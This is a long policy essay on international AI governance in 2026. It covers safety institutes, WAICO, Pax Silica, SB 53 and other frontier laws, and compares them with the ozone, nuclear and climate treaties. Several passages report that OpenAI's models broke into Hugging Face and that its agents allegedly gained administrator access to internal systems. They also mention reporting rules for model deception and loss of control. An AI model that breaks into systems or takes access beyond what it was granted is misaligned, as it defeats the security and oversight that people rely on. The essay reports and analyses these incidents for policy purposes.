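The safety institutes are the most useful part of the network for frontier models, because their staff can test the models. They grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The American member, CAISI, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. If the most important American tests move to the NSA, whose benchmark is classified, institutes abroad will have less to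 learn from CAISI.

The summits have moved away from safety since Bletchley. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* finds that they now give more attention to innovation and national AI champions, while researchers concerned with ethics and safety meet at events outside the official programme. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging, pointing to growing international participation in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026. Both may be right, since an agenda of growth and investment is easier for governments to support. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027.

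China's prime minister proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A council will make its decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists support for open-source AI among its functions.

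### Linking or splitting?

Cihon and colleagues suggested watching whether the bodies in a fragmented system contradict one another, take steps to work together, and fill gaps in coverage. The meetings of mid-2026 provide evidence on each.

There was little disagreement about the risks. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, by another group of experts, both cover job losses, biological threats and harm to people's autonomy. Participants at a July meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said the safety reports' risk categories also appear in Chinese AI law. This agreement is encouraging, but Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two reports are not wholly independent.

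Cooperation was patchier. Officials updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May, but the G7 leaders didn't mention it in their texts at Évian in June. Their summit also ended a long rise in the share of G7 commitments that concern digital matters. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, attributes this largely to the total number of commitments, so the change doesn't show that leaders had lost interest. The United States took part in the Geneva dialogue only at working level. At a UN telecommunications summit, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluations of AI models. This could connect Chinese testers with the safety institutes or create a second testing network.

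The bodies in the table most clearly lacked a way for governments to tell one another about dangerous AI incidents. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for this through their trade talks, outside those bodies. Participants at the July meeting had doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two countries first cooperated on specific issues.

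Two groups of states are forming around the United States and China. Pax Silica, an American partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June summit, including the EU. WAICO, the group around China, has no Western members. Participants at the July meeting feared that the two initiatives would deepen the division. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) argues that competing American, Chinese and UN approaches make it harder for countries with limited capacity to shape their own future.

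Some countries, however, take part in groups on both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Brazil was a guest at the G7 summit and is a founding member of WAICO. In *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, Stan (2026) counts ten African countries among WAICO's original 29 members, although the July participants thought it had few. Many governments seem to want access to technology from both sides. For example, several Pax Silica members sought reassurance about American models after Washington blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5.

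WAICO could still become part of the wider network. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, and the council may admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer, suggests that WAICO's work would have to be a cornerstone of any legal instrument on AI that the UN panel might have to draft. For now, participants at the July meeting saw WAICO more as a display than a set of commitments. Governments that want capacity-building first may still value it because China is offering them that.

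### Does AI governance resemble climate governance?

*Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026), a preprint of a handbook chapter, describes four older regimes that AI governance might come to resemble and compares them on five dimensions.

| | Aviation | Climate change | Organic food | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | High, with local implementation | Low | Mostly low, with some common logos | Very low |
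| Monitoring and enforcement | Robust and costly | More monitoring than enforcement | Light and inconsistent | Open code, no formal enforcement |
| Adaptability | Mostly lasting rules | Changing targets | Still adapting | Flexible |
| Who leads | Governments, with industry | States, industry and civil society | Mainly private firms | Technical contributors |
| Scope | Mainly safety | Emissions, plus wider social aims | Health, animals and the environment | Broad |

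Schiff thinks the way countries coordinate on AI most resembles the climate regime, because governments agree on general goals and each decides how to pursue them. Schiff compares the ways they monitor companies to several other fields. Safety tests resemble aviation, published model reports resemble open-source software, and private audits resemble organic food certification. Organic producers can choose a favourable certifier, and AI developers can do the same with auditors under Illinois's law.

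Events in 2026 support part of the forecast. The UN panel assesses evidence without telling governments what to do, much as the IPCC does. None of the international bodies can penalise a developer, so enforcement remains national. Schiff also warned that the climate regime's faults would carry over to AI governance, including weak enforcement and inequality between rich and poor countries.

In other respects AI governance is behind the climate regime. Climate negotiators have a common measure, tonnes of emissions, and a shared temperature goal. AI negotiators have neither, and companies still disagree about how to measure what their models can do. Countries in the Paris Agreement submit national pledges that others can examine, whereas countries in the Global Dialogue are not asked to. Rivalry is also sharper over AI, because a country benefits when its rival cuts emissions but may see its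 rival's AI as a threat and try to keep its best models and chips from that rival.

The climate regime also has a permanent centre, a 1992 UN convention under which governments meet almost every year. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would increase by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the Dialogue's two sessions.

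## Do voluntary rules lead to binding law or delay it?

Most of the international bodies in the network can only ask developers to make promises. The value of those promises depends partly on what legislators do next. Supporters of voluntary rules think the rules give legislators a tested text, because once a few firms have tried a practice and shown that it is affordable, it is easier to require of everyone. Critics argue that promises remove the pressure to legislate, and that firms will already have written any law that does follow.

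The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A voluntary rule can affect both when a law passes and what it contains, so it could lead to an earlier but weaker law.

### Three uses of a private rule

In *Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), Auld, Casovan and colleagues describe three ways companies and campaign groups use private rules. They may "oppose and fend off" states, using the rules to keep government out. They may "engage and push" states to adopt particular rules. Or they may "lead and inspire" states by showing that a kind of regulation is possible and supplying a blueprint for it.

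Carleton University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence Through Ethical Standards* bases these patterns on private governance of sustainability. Well-known cases from that field illustrate them. American chemical makers adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and made stricter laws likely. Organic farming groups certified farms themselves and then sought a national law, which Congress passed in 1990. After governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992, environmental groups and timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council. Some governments later accepted its certificates when they bought wood.

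The organic case also shows how a private rule can change on its way into law. The US Agriculture Department's first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge, practices that most organic farmers rejected. After about 275,000 public comments, officials excluded all three.

Auld and colleagues found that AI ethics standards in 2022 mostly fitted a pattern they called "engage and push", which might favour the earliest standards through path dependence. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute is published in the Journal of European Public Policy!* cites the Toronto Declaration as an example, in which Amnesty International and Access Now pressed governments and companies to deal with AI's risks. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the institute, which was developing its own certification programme, and they disclosed this interest.

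The article also identifies three sources of instability. Growing demand for regulation could lead companies to fend off laws they consider costly and ineffective. A prominent failure, or "focusing event", could change what people want the rules to cover. Standards could also multiply through "localisation", as professions and countries adapt them to their own needs.

Frontier developers best fit "engage and push" in 2025 and especially in 2026. In 2025 Anthropic published a model transparency law for legislators, while OpenAI opposed California's SB 53. By June 2026 OpenAI had its own blueprint for a federal law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's blueprint would also override state frontier laws, so a company can push one government to act while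 trying to limit what others can do.

### One duty in seven texts

The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it began as company policy. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

| Text | Whom it binds | What they must write or publish | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, 2023 | The company that wrote the policy | Whatever it chooses | The company | None |
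| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | A public framework for severe risks, due by February 2025 | The companies | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Developers that sign | A full framework for the AI Office, and a public summary where needed | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
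| SB 53, September 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | A public framework, with redactions | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, final version | Much the same developers | A public framework, with redactions | New York's attorney general and financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | A public framework | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Up to $1 million a day |
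| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | A framework that follows federal rules | Auditors and other licensed organisations | Among other powers, Commerce could suspend a dangerous model |

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave the practice a deadline and extended it to companies in China, South Korea and the Gulf. The signatories also made the strongest promise in the series, that they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary from the time, also called it regrettable that the commitments contained nothing on companies' internal use of their models.

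Companies only partly complied with the Seoul commitments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B− for compliance and the other leading developers a C or worse.

The EU's Code of Practice added a regulator. The AI Act imposes the duties, and the Code sets out one way to meet them, so Meta's refusal to sign in 2025 did not exempt it from the Act. The Code also keeps a version of the Seoul promise by letting signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must get an outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable experts. However, the public sees less than before because signatories send their full frameworks privately to the AI Office. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from SB 53's sponsor, Senator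 Scott Wiener, contrasts this with California's disclosures, which are less detailed but public.

California turned developers' own promises into legal duties. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), large developers must follow the frameworks they publish and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and their reasons. However, legislators dropped the promise to hold back a dangerous model. A July 2025 version of the bill required outside evaluators, but the final law only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to industry lobbying.

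Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving that promise out, so a lawyer advising a developer today would have good reason to recommend fewer and vaguer promises. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training. The timing is weak evidence that SB 53 influenced the decision, because Anthropic gave a different reason and OpenAI had loosened its own framework before the law passed.

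California's fines are also small. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million.

New York's legislators had gone further by passing the RAISE Act, which barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025) praised this ban. The governor signed the act a month later on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Earlier drafts had also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. New York did gain a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and an office that can write rules.

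California's SB 53 gave later legislators a convenient starting point but did not lock them in. CSIS suggests that its milder text had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed, and there is some support for this. New York's governor could have signed a stricter bill unamended, and developers could plausibly have opposed anything stricter as a departure from a text they found acceptable. But Illinois added compulsory audits within months, and the federal drafts included audits too, so legislators could depart from SB 53 and were willing to accept the drawbacks of doing so.

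The FRONTIER Act would bring back the power to stop a model but give it to the government, whereas the Seoul signatories had kept it for themselves.

### Why companies support rules they already follow

Similar texts don't prove that the voluntary rules caused the laws. CSIS points out that many of the same experts, campaigners and companies took part in drafting the American laws and the EU's Code. SB 53 provides more direct evidence. Its findings describe the publication of frameworks as an existing industry practice, but one that fell short because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Wiener's office described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments. California therefore took the content of its law from voluntary rules, and uneven reporting under those rules was one reason to pass it.

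A simple example with invented numbers shows how a company might first use a voluntary rule to fend off a law and later support one. Suppose a developer sees a 50 per cent chance of a strict law that would cost it 100. Adopting a framework costs 15 and lowers that chance to 30 per cent. The expected saving is

(0.5 − 0.3) × 100 = 20,

so adopting the framework is worthwhile. A law that required every developer to do the same would then cost this company nothing extra and its rivals 15 each. It gains from that law but still loses from the strict one. On this reasoning, a company can sincerely support legislation and still oppose every clause that goes beyond its own practice.

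The example fits 2025 better than 2026, when Anthropic asked for government tests that could block its own models. OpenAI's June blueprint fits the pattern more closely. It includes a compulsory federal test before release, but Khan notes that the tester couldn't block a model and that the developer could release it if the tester missed a deadline. The developer would also write its own framework and decide what to redact, and the annual auditor would mainly check whether the developer had followed that framework. This is close to the critics' fear that firms will write the rules.

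### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

A law that stays close to industry practice can set a reporting threshold too high to cover incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 requires reporting of a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and of deception by a model only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

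OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed to define such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not an attack on OpenAI's own systems, although the state alleges that the company's agents gained administrator access to some of them. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of internal security controls. The proposal is a real concession from a company that had opposed SB 53, but the definition deserves close independent review.

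California sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state wins on that point, a voluntary promise will have had legal force without a special AI statute. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* had raised a similar possibility, that courts might use published safety policies to judge what counts as reasonable care.

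A company can avoid lawsuits over misleading statements by promising less. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so the two kinds of law work better together than alone.

### Promises without a law

Britain is the clearest case of voluntary rules accompanied by inaction. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let the government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet allowed this testing. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry about compulsory rules, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

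Canada's government issued a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, meant to serve until its planned AI law took effect. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament suspended. In the United States, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies in July 2023, and Congress has still not passed a statute on frontier models.

Companies have also cited voluntary rules as a reason to limit binding ones. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators accepted only a narrow version of this idea. The state may let developers follow a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting instead of California's rules, if the federal document is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option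 but ignores the federal document breaks state law, so otherwise voluntary guidance would become binding.

California's delay is harder to blame on voluntary rules. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years. But the members of Congress who urged a veto called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". They could have made that objection even if there were no voluntary rules, although those rules may have made the veto easier to defend.

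The Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison of the EU, California and Britain, because many of the same companies operate in all three. The EU and California have passed binding rules since 2024, while Britain has relied on cooperation. Voluntary commitments therefore neither prevent a law nor guarantee one. They seem to influence what a law contains much more than when it arrives, which depends more on who holds power and what has recently gone wrong.

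### Legal protection for best practice

In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo (2026), a California Democrat, proposes a bill that would combine voluntary rules with a legal reward. CAISI would identify the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk. If a model met them, its developer would be protected from liability under state law for that category. CAISI would raise the standard as practices improved, which Liccardo hopes would start a "race to the top".

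The reward for qualifying is protection from liability, so it is worth little if states rarely hold developers liable, and it would be worth nothing if Congress overrode state liability for everyone. Liccardo expects pressure from the states to make the protection more attractive. His voluntary scheme therefore depends on binding state law, much as industry standards depend on a credible threat of regulation.

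The industry's best practice may also be far from good. In a rating cited by CSIS, the non-profit SaferAI gave the best company 34 per cent for the maturity of its risk management. Under Liccardo's plan, the company with the best safeguards could earn protection even if those safeguards were poor, and someone its model harmed might be unable to sue under state law. Liccardo argues that model tests are too unreliable for conventional regulation, yet CAISI would need some reliable way to decide which models were safest.

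Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead let federal agencies turn the best industry practices into mandatory minimum standards. This would keep the knowledge gained from voluntary rules while preventing developers from opting out. Liccardo's bill deals better with companies that resist regulation, because it offers them something they want.

State legislators have tried related schemes. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an early version of California's SB 813, which would have offered legal protection to companies that volunteered for outside certification. That version stalled in 2025, but the state enacted a later one in 2026. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have also enacted laws on independent verification. Researchers could eventually compare how many companies volunteer under different rewards.

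### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would compare firms' conduct before and after the duty to follow a framework became enforceable. SB 53 provides a starting date, 1 January 2026, and its revenue threshold leaves some developers outside the main duties. Researchers could measure how often each firm did what its framework promised, then calculate

effect of the law = change among covered firms − change among other firms.

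For example, if covered firms went from keeping 60 per cent of their promises to 80 per cent, while other firms went from 50 to 60, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. Researchers would also have to count the promises that firms deleted, because otherwise a firm could improve its score by promising less.

Very few firms are large enough for the law to cover, and smaller developers may not be a fair comparison. The Hugging Face break-in also changed how the whole industry behaved, and EU enforcement began in the same summer. A statistical result would therefore be weak unless investigators could also see why companies made particular decisions. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. The emergency office's first annual report on incidents, due by 1 January 2027, will be less useful because it will combine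 and anonymise the companies' reports.

In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox made a similar comparison between chemical firms in Responsible Care and firms outside it, and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. The code had no explicit penalties at the time. If AI frameworks showed a similar result before 2026, and only the firms that SB 53 covers improved afterward, that would be strong evidence that voluntary rules need a law behind them. If covered firms changed no more than the others, the law might be too weak or the firms might already have been keeping their promises, and the unredacted records could show which.

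## Does national regulation help or hinder an international agreement?

Once a voluntary rule becomes national law, a country's diplomats have to defend it abroad. People who want national law first think it helps an international agreement because it can supply the inspectors, agreed definitions and domestic support that a treaty needs. Their critics reply that each country will write different definitions, build agencies and businesses around them, and then refuse to change them. Governments may also write rules that favour their own companies. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) adds that national standards are less viable when countries are racing each other, because each has a reason to relax them.

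### What a legislature will accept

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a national leader as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups. A deal reached at the first table fails if the players at the second reject it. Putnam calls all the deals that would win approval at home a country's "win-set", and two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

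Domestic approval of a treaty can take forms other than a legislative vote. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. China's leaders also have to negotiate at home, even though their legislature is unlikely to vote a treaty down.

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how many days a developer must wait for outside tests before it releases a powerful model. All the numbers are invented. Legislators in A would accept anything from 0 to 60 days, and those in B anything from 40 to 100. The width of the overlap is the lower of the two maximums minus the higher of the two minimums:

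60 − 40 = 20 days.

| Law in country A | What A accepts | What B accepts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–60 | 40–100 | 40–60 |
| Developers must wait 50 days for tests | 50–80 | 40–100 | 50–80 |
| Developers get a decision within 45 days | 0–45 | 40–100 | 40–45 |
| Developers get a decision within 30 days | 0–30 | 40–100 | None |

The law in the second row widens the overlap from 20 days to 30. A's developers already wait 50 days at home, so they want foreign rivals to wait too, and A's legislators will now accept up to 80 days. But the legislators will no longer accept less than 50, since that would let foreign firms release sooner. If A were negotiating with a third country that would accept only 20 to 45 days, the same law would leave no overlap and end the talks.

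A narrow range can also be an advantage. In the third row, any deal must be close to what A's developers want, and A's negotiators can honestly say that they could never get more approved at home. Putnam cites the Panama Canal talks, in which American officials warned Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the result. The fourth row shows the risk that a range can become so narrow that no deal is possible.

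Whether national regulation helps or hinders an international agreement depends mostly on what happens if the talks fail. Legislators compare a proposed treaty with having no treaty, not with an ideal one. A domestic law changes who suffers if there is no treaty, so it can change what legislators will accept even if nobody's opinion of the treaty itself changes.

An international agreement can also help a government pass laws at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, promised a fiscal stimulus that he privately favoured but might never have got past domestic opponents. President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices, a step Congress had resisted. Both kept their promises. A government that wants to regulate its AI developers could similarly use an international promise to get a law passed, so national law need not always come first.

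### Three histories

| | Early national choice | First international attempt | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | US ban on most aerosol uses, 1978 | Vienna Convention, 1985, with no limits | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Nuclear energy | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Baruch Plan, 1946, which failed | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957, and Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Climate | Byrd–Hagel resolution, 1997 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997, which the US never ratified | Paris Agreement, 2015 |

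These cases are famous partly because governments eventually reached an agreement, so they can show how national law shapes a treaty but not how often it prevents one.

### Ozone: the law that had not yet come

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. American consumers reacted before their government did. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts American producers' loss at about 20 per cent of the world market.

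At first, national rules got in the way of a treaty on CFCs. In early 1985 the Toronto Group, which included the United States, mainly proposed deep cuts in the use of CFCs in aerosols, which the Americans had already made. The European Community wanted a smaller aerosol cut and a cap on production capacity, which matched its own rules. The European Commission's *Some Observations on the Alternative control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985) calls the rival plan "a multi-option to disaster", because other uses of CFCs could keep growing. The criticism was fair, but European factories were running at about 65 per cent of capacity, so the Community's cap would have let them raise output by more than half. Each side was proposing a treaty that would require little change from it, and the convention they signed that March contained no limits.

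A different American law then helped break the deadlock. In 1977 Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. Officials did not have to prove that a chemical was harmful, as Benedick told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). An environmental group sued the EPA for failing to act, and a 1986 settlement set a deadline for a decision. State Department lawyers advised in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (Colson and Kennedy, 1987) that a court would probably overturn a decision to do nothing.

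Without a treaty, American chemical companies would now probably face strict regulation at home while their foreign competitors faced none. Their trade association accepted the idea of global limits in September 1986. In talking points for a cabinet-level meeting the following June, Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called unilateral controls "the worst possible outcome" for American industry and consumers (Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*). The threat of domestic regulation had made a treaty more attractive to the companies best placed to block it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, gives much the same explanation.

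The threat to regulate alone worked partly because the government held off on carrying it out. The State Department had warned in 1986 that acting alone before an agreement could undercut global controls. After the signing, EPA head Lee Thomas still worried that other countries might not join if the United States imposed the limits independently, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The agency therefore made its new rules depend on ratification.

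A shared definition of consumption also helped, because negotiators no longer had to choose between the American and European ways of regulating. The *Montreal Protocol* defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, imports 10 and exports 30 consumes 80, whether the chemical ends up in spray cans or refrigerators.

There are good rival explanations. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. President Reagan's economists then estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost. The National Security Archive (2024) thinks their analysis must have played a major role in Reagan's decision to overrule opponents in his cabinet.

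Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price of the old chemicals if regulation created a market for them. DeSombre points out that the substitutes weren't ready and that DuPont had stopped looking for them in the early 1980s. Both accounts can be true, because DuPont had identified promising chemicals but had no reason to develop them until regulation looked likely. Its officials also believed that strict domestic rules were coming, so the profit explanation partly depends on the legal one.

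The 1977 law probably mattered in its own right. Congress could have required stronger proof, and a court deadline kept the issue on the agenda of an administration that disliked regulation. The case that the 1978 aerosol ban mattered is weaker. It gave American industry a grievance against its foreign competitors, but it also left the United States without the easy first reduction that other countries could still make.

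### Nuclear energy: inspection in exchange for supply

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. No country would be able to veto punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first. On 1 August President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. It prohibited sharing information with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed.

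The Act probably did not cause the Baruch Plan's failure. Stalin had already ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb, and Soviet objections concerned inspection, the veto and the American monopoly. Under the Act, any of its provisions would lapse if they conflicted with a later international agreement that the Senate or Congress had approved. The Act had a clearer effect on Britain, which lost access to its wartime partner's work and decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, although British ministers also wanted one for status.

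A later national choice did more to shape the treaty. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that the United States could supply reactors and fuel to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Many of the resulting agreements let American inspectors check that countries kept this promise. The IAEA opened in 1957 and took over much of this inspection during the 1960s. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspectors, American export law had already got countries used to accepting inspections in exchange for reactors and fuel.

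The main rival explanation is that Washington and Moscow both feared the spread of nuclear weapons, especially after China's first test in 1964. That fear is probably a better explanation than American law for why they wanted a treaty, but it doesn't explain as well why the treaty used the inspection system it did.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also formalised the lead of the states that developed weapons first. It recognises as nuclear powers only states that had tested a device before 1967, and it does not require them to accept inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the IAEA largely monitors regional powers, and that great powers have never submitted to monitoring as intrusive. This is discouraging for AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

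### Climate: designing around the Senate

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any climate agreement that bound rich countries without also setting scheduled commitments for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. But governments had agreed two years earlier that the coming negotiations would add no commitments for developing countries, so they could not produce a treaty that met the Senate's terms. President Clinton's negotiators still accepted a 7 per cent cut from 1990 levels at Kyoto that December. His administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", meaning that a government breaks a promise because it cannot get approval at home.

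The Paris negotiators learned from this. They let each country choose its own target and did not make meeting it a legal duty, so President Obama could join without the Senate's approval. An older national law also helped him make a credible offer. In 2007 the Supreme Court had ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. Obama could therefore promise China in 2014 that the United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, using existing powers for much of the cut.

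The resolution may have changed little. It was not binding, and the unanimous vote suggests that the opposition already existed. China and India would also have resisted targets set by others, and cheaper solar and wind power had made pledges easier by 2015. The constitutional rule that a third of senators can block a treaty influenced the agreement's design more than the resolution did. Because of that rule, the agreement was designed so that a president could join it without the Senate's approval, which meant a later president could also leave it without that approval.

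### How far the cases carry over

A few private companies produce most of what an AI treaty would cover, as was the case with ozone-depleting chemicals. If one country imposes costly rules on its own AI developers, they may lobby for the same rules abroad, as the chemical companies did. But the ozone treaty gave DuPont a market for its substitute chemicals, and it is less clear what a frontier developer would sell if governments agreed to slow it down.

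The nuclear comparison is harder to apply to AI because private companies own the laboratories. The 1946 Act made the American government the owner of the country's fissile material, so the government could promise access to it. It cannot promise foreign inspectors access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's laboratories unless those companies agree or Congress gives it the power. A national law on access is therefore close to a precondition for a serious treaty.

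Fast change is a problem for any fixed limit, but the ozone treaty partly solves it. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten controls on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party six months after formal notice, without another round of ratification. The Senate would have to approve such a mechanism once, in advance. DeSombre credits these adjustments with turning the original 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by 1999 into a complete phase-out by 1996 in developed countries.

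Even CFCs had a large black market, and industry estimates in the 1990s suggested that up to a fifth of those in use were smuggled. Stolen model weights are harder to control because they aren't used up, and a thief can make as many copies as there is hardware to run them. The older treaties therefore offer better guidance on chips and training runs than on leaked models.

### National testers as future verifiers

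The IAEA took over inspections that a national government had begun, and AI testing institutes could develop in the same way. Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one agreed on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, including how hard testers must try to get the model's best performance. Each would test its own country's models and send the other its methods and results. The other institute would repeat the test through a secure connection, without receiving the model's weights. If the results differed, a joint team would investigate why.

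Testing by national institutes would check only the models that developers showed them. Finding a secret model would still require information about chips or electricity use, or reports from whistleblowers. The institutes would also have to explain their tests to each other, which is difficult with a classified benchmark like the NSA's. China's tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. National testing helps a treaty only if the United States and China learn to test for some of the same things.

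### Export controls as leverage and grievance

American chip controls leave China worse off if there is no agreement, which in Putnam's framework should make more deals acceptable to Beijing. The effect may weaken as Chinese firms learn to make better chips. The controls also give Chinese officials who distrust the United States a good argument against admitting inspectors.

Past agreements suggest that trade restrictions can keep their leverage and cause less grievance if excluded countries can gain access by meeting stated conditions. After 1954 the United States withheld nuclear supplies from countries that refused its conditions, but a country that accepted them could get a reactor. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and any of them could end the restriction by joining. The United States does not appear to have offered China chips on comparable terms, with published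 conditions about inspection. Its June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models also set no public standard, so even friendly governments could not know what would restore their access or prevent another cut-off.

### What counts as an incident

The United States and China agreed to report AI incidents to each other before defining what counts as an incident. American law already has several definitions, and the narrow one in California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. *International AI Institutions* reviews a proposal for a Global AI Observatory, which would include a worldwide incident database with a standard format. The format would make reports comparable, but governments would still have to decide what to report.

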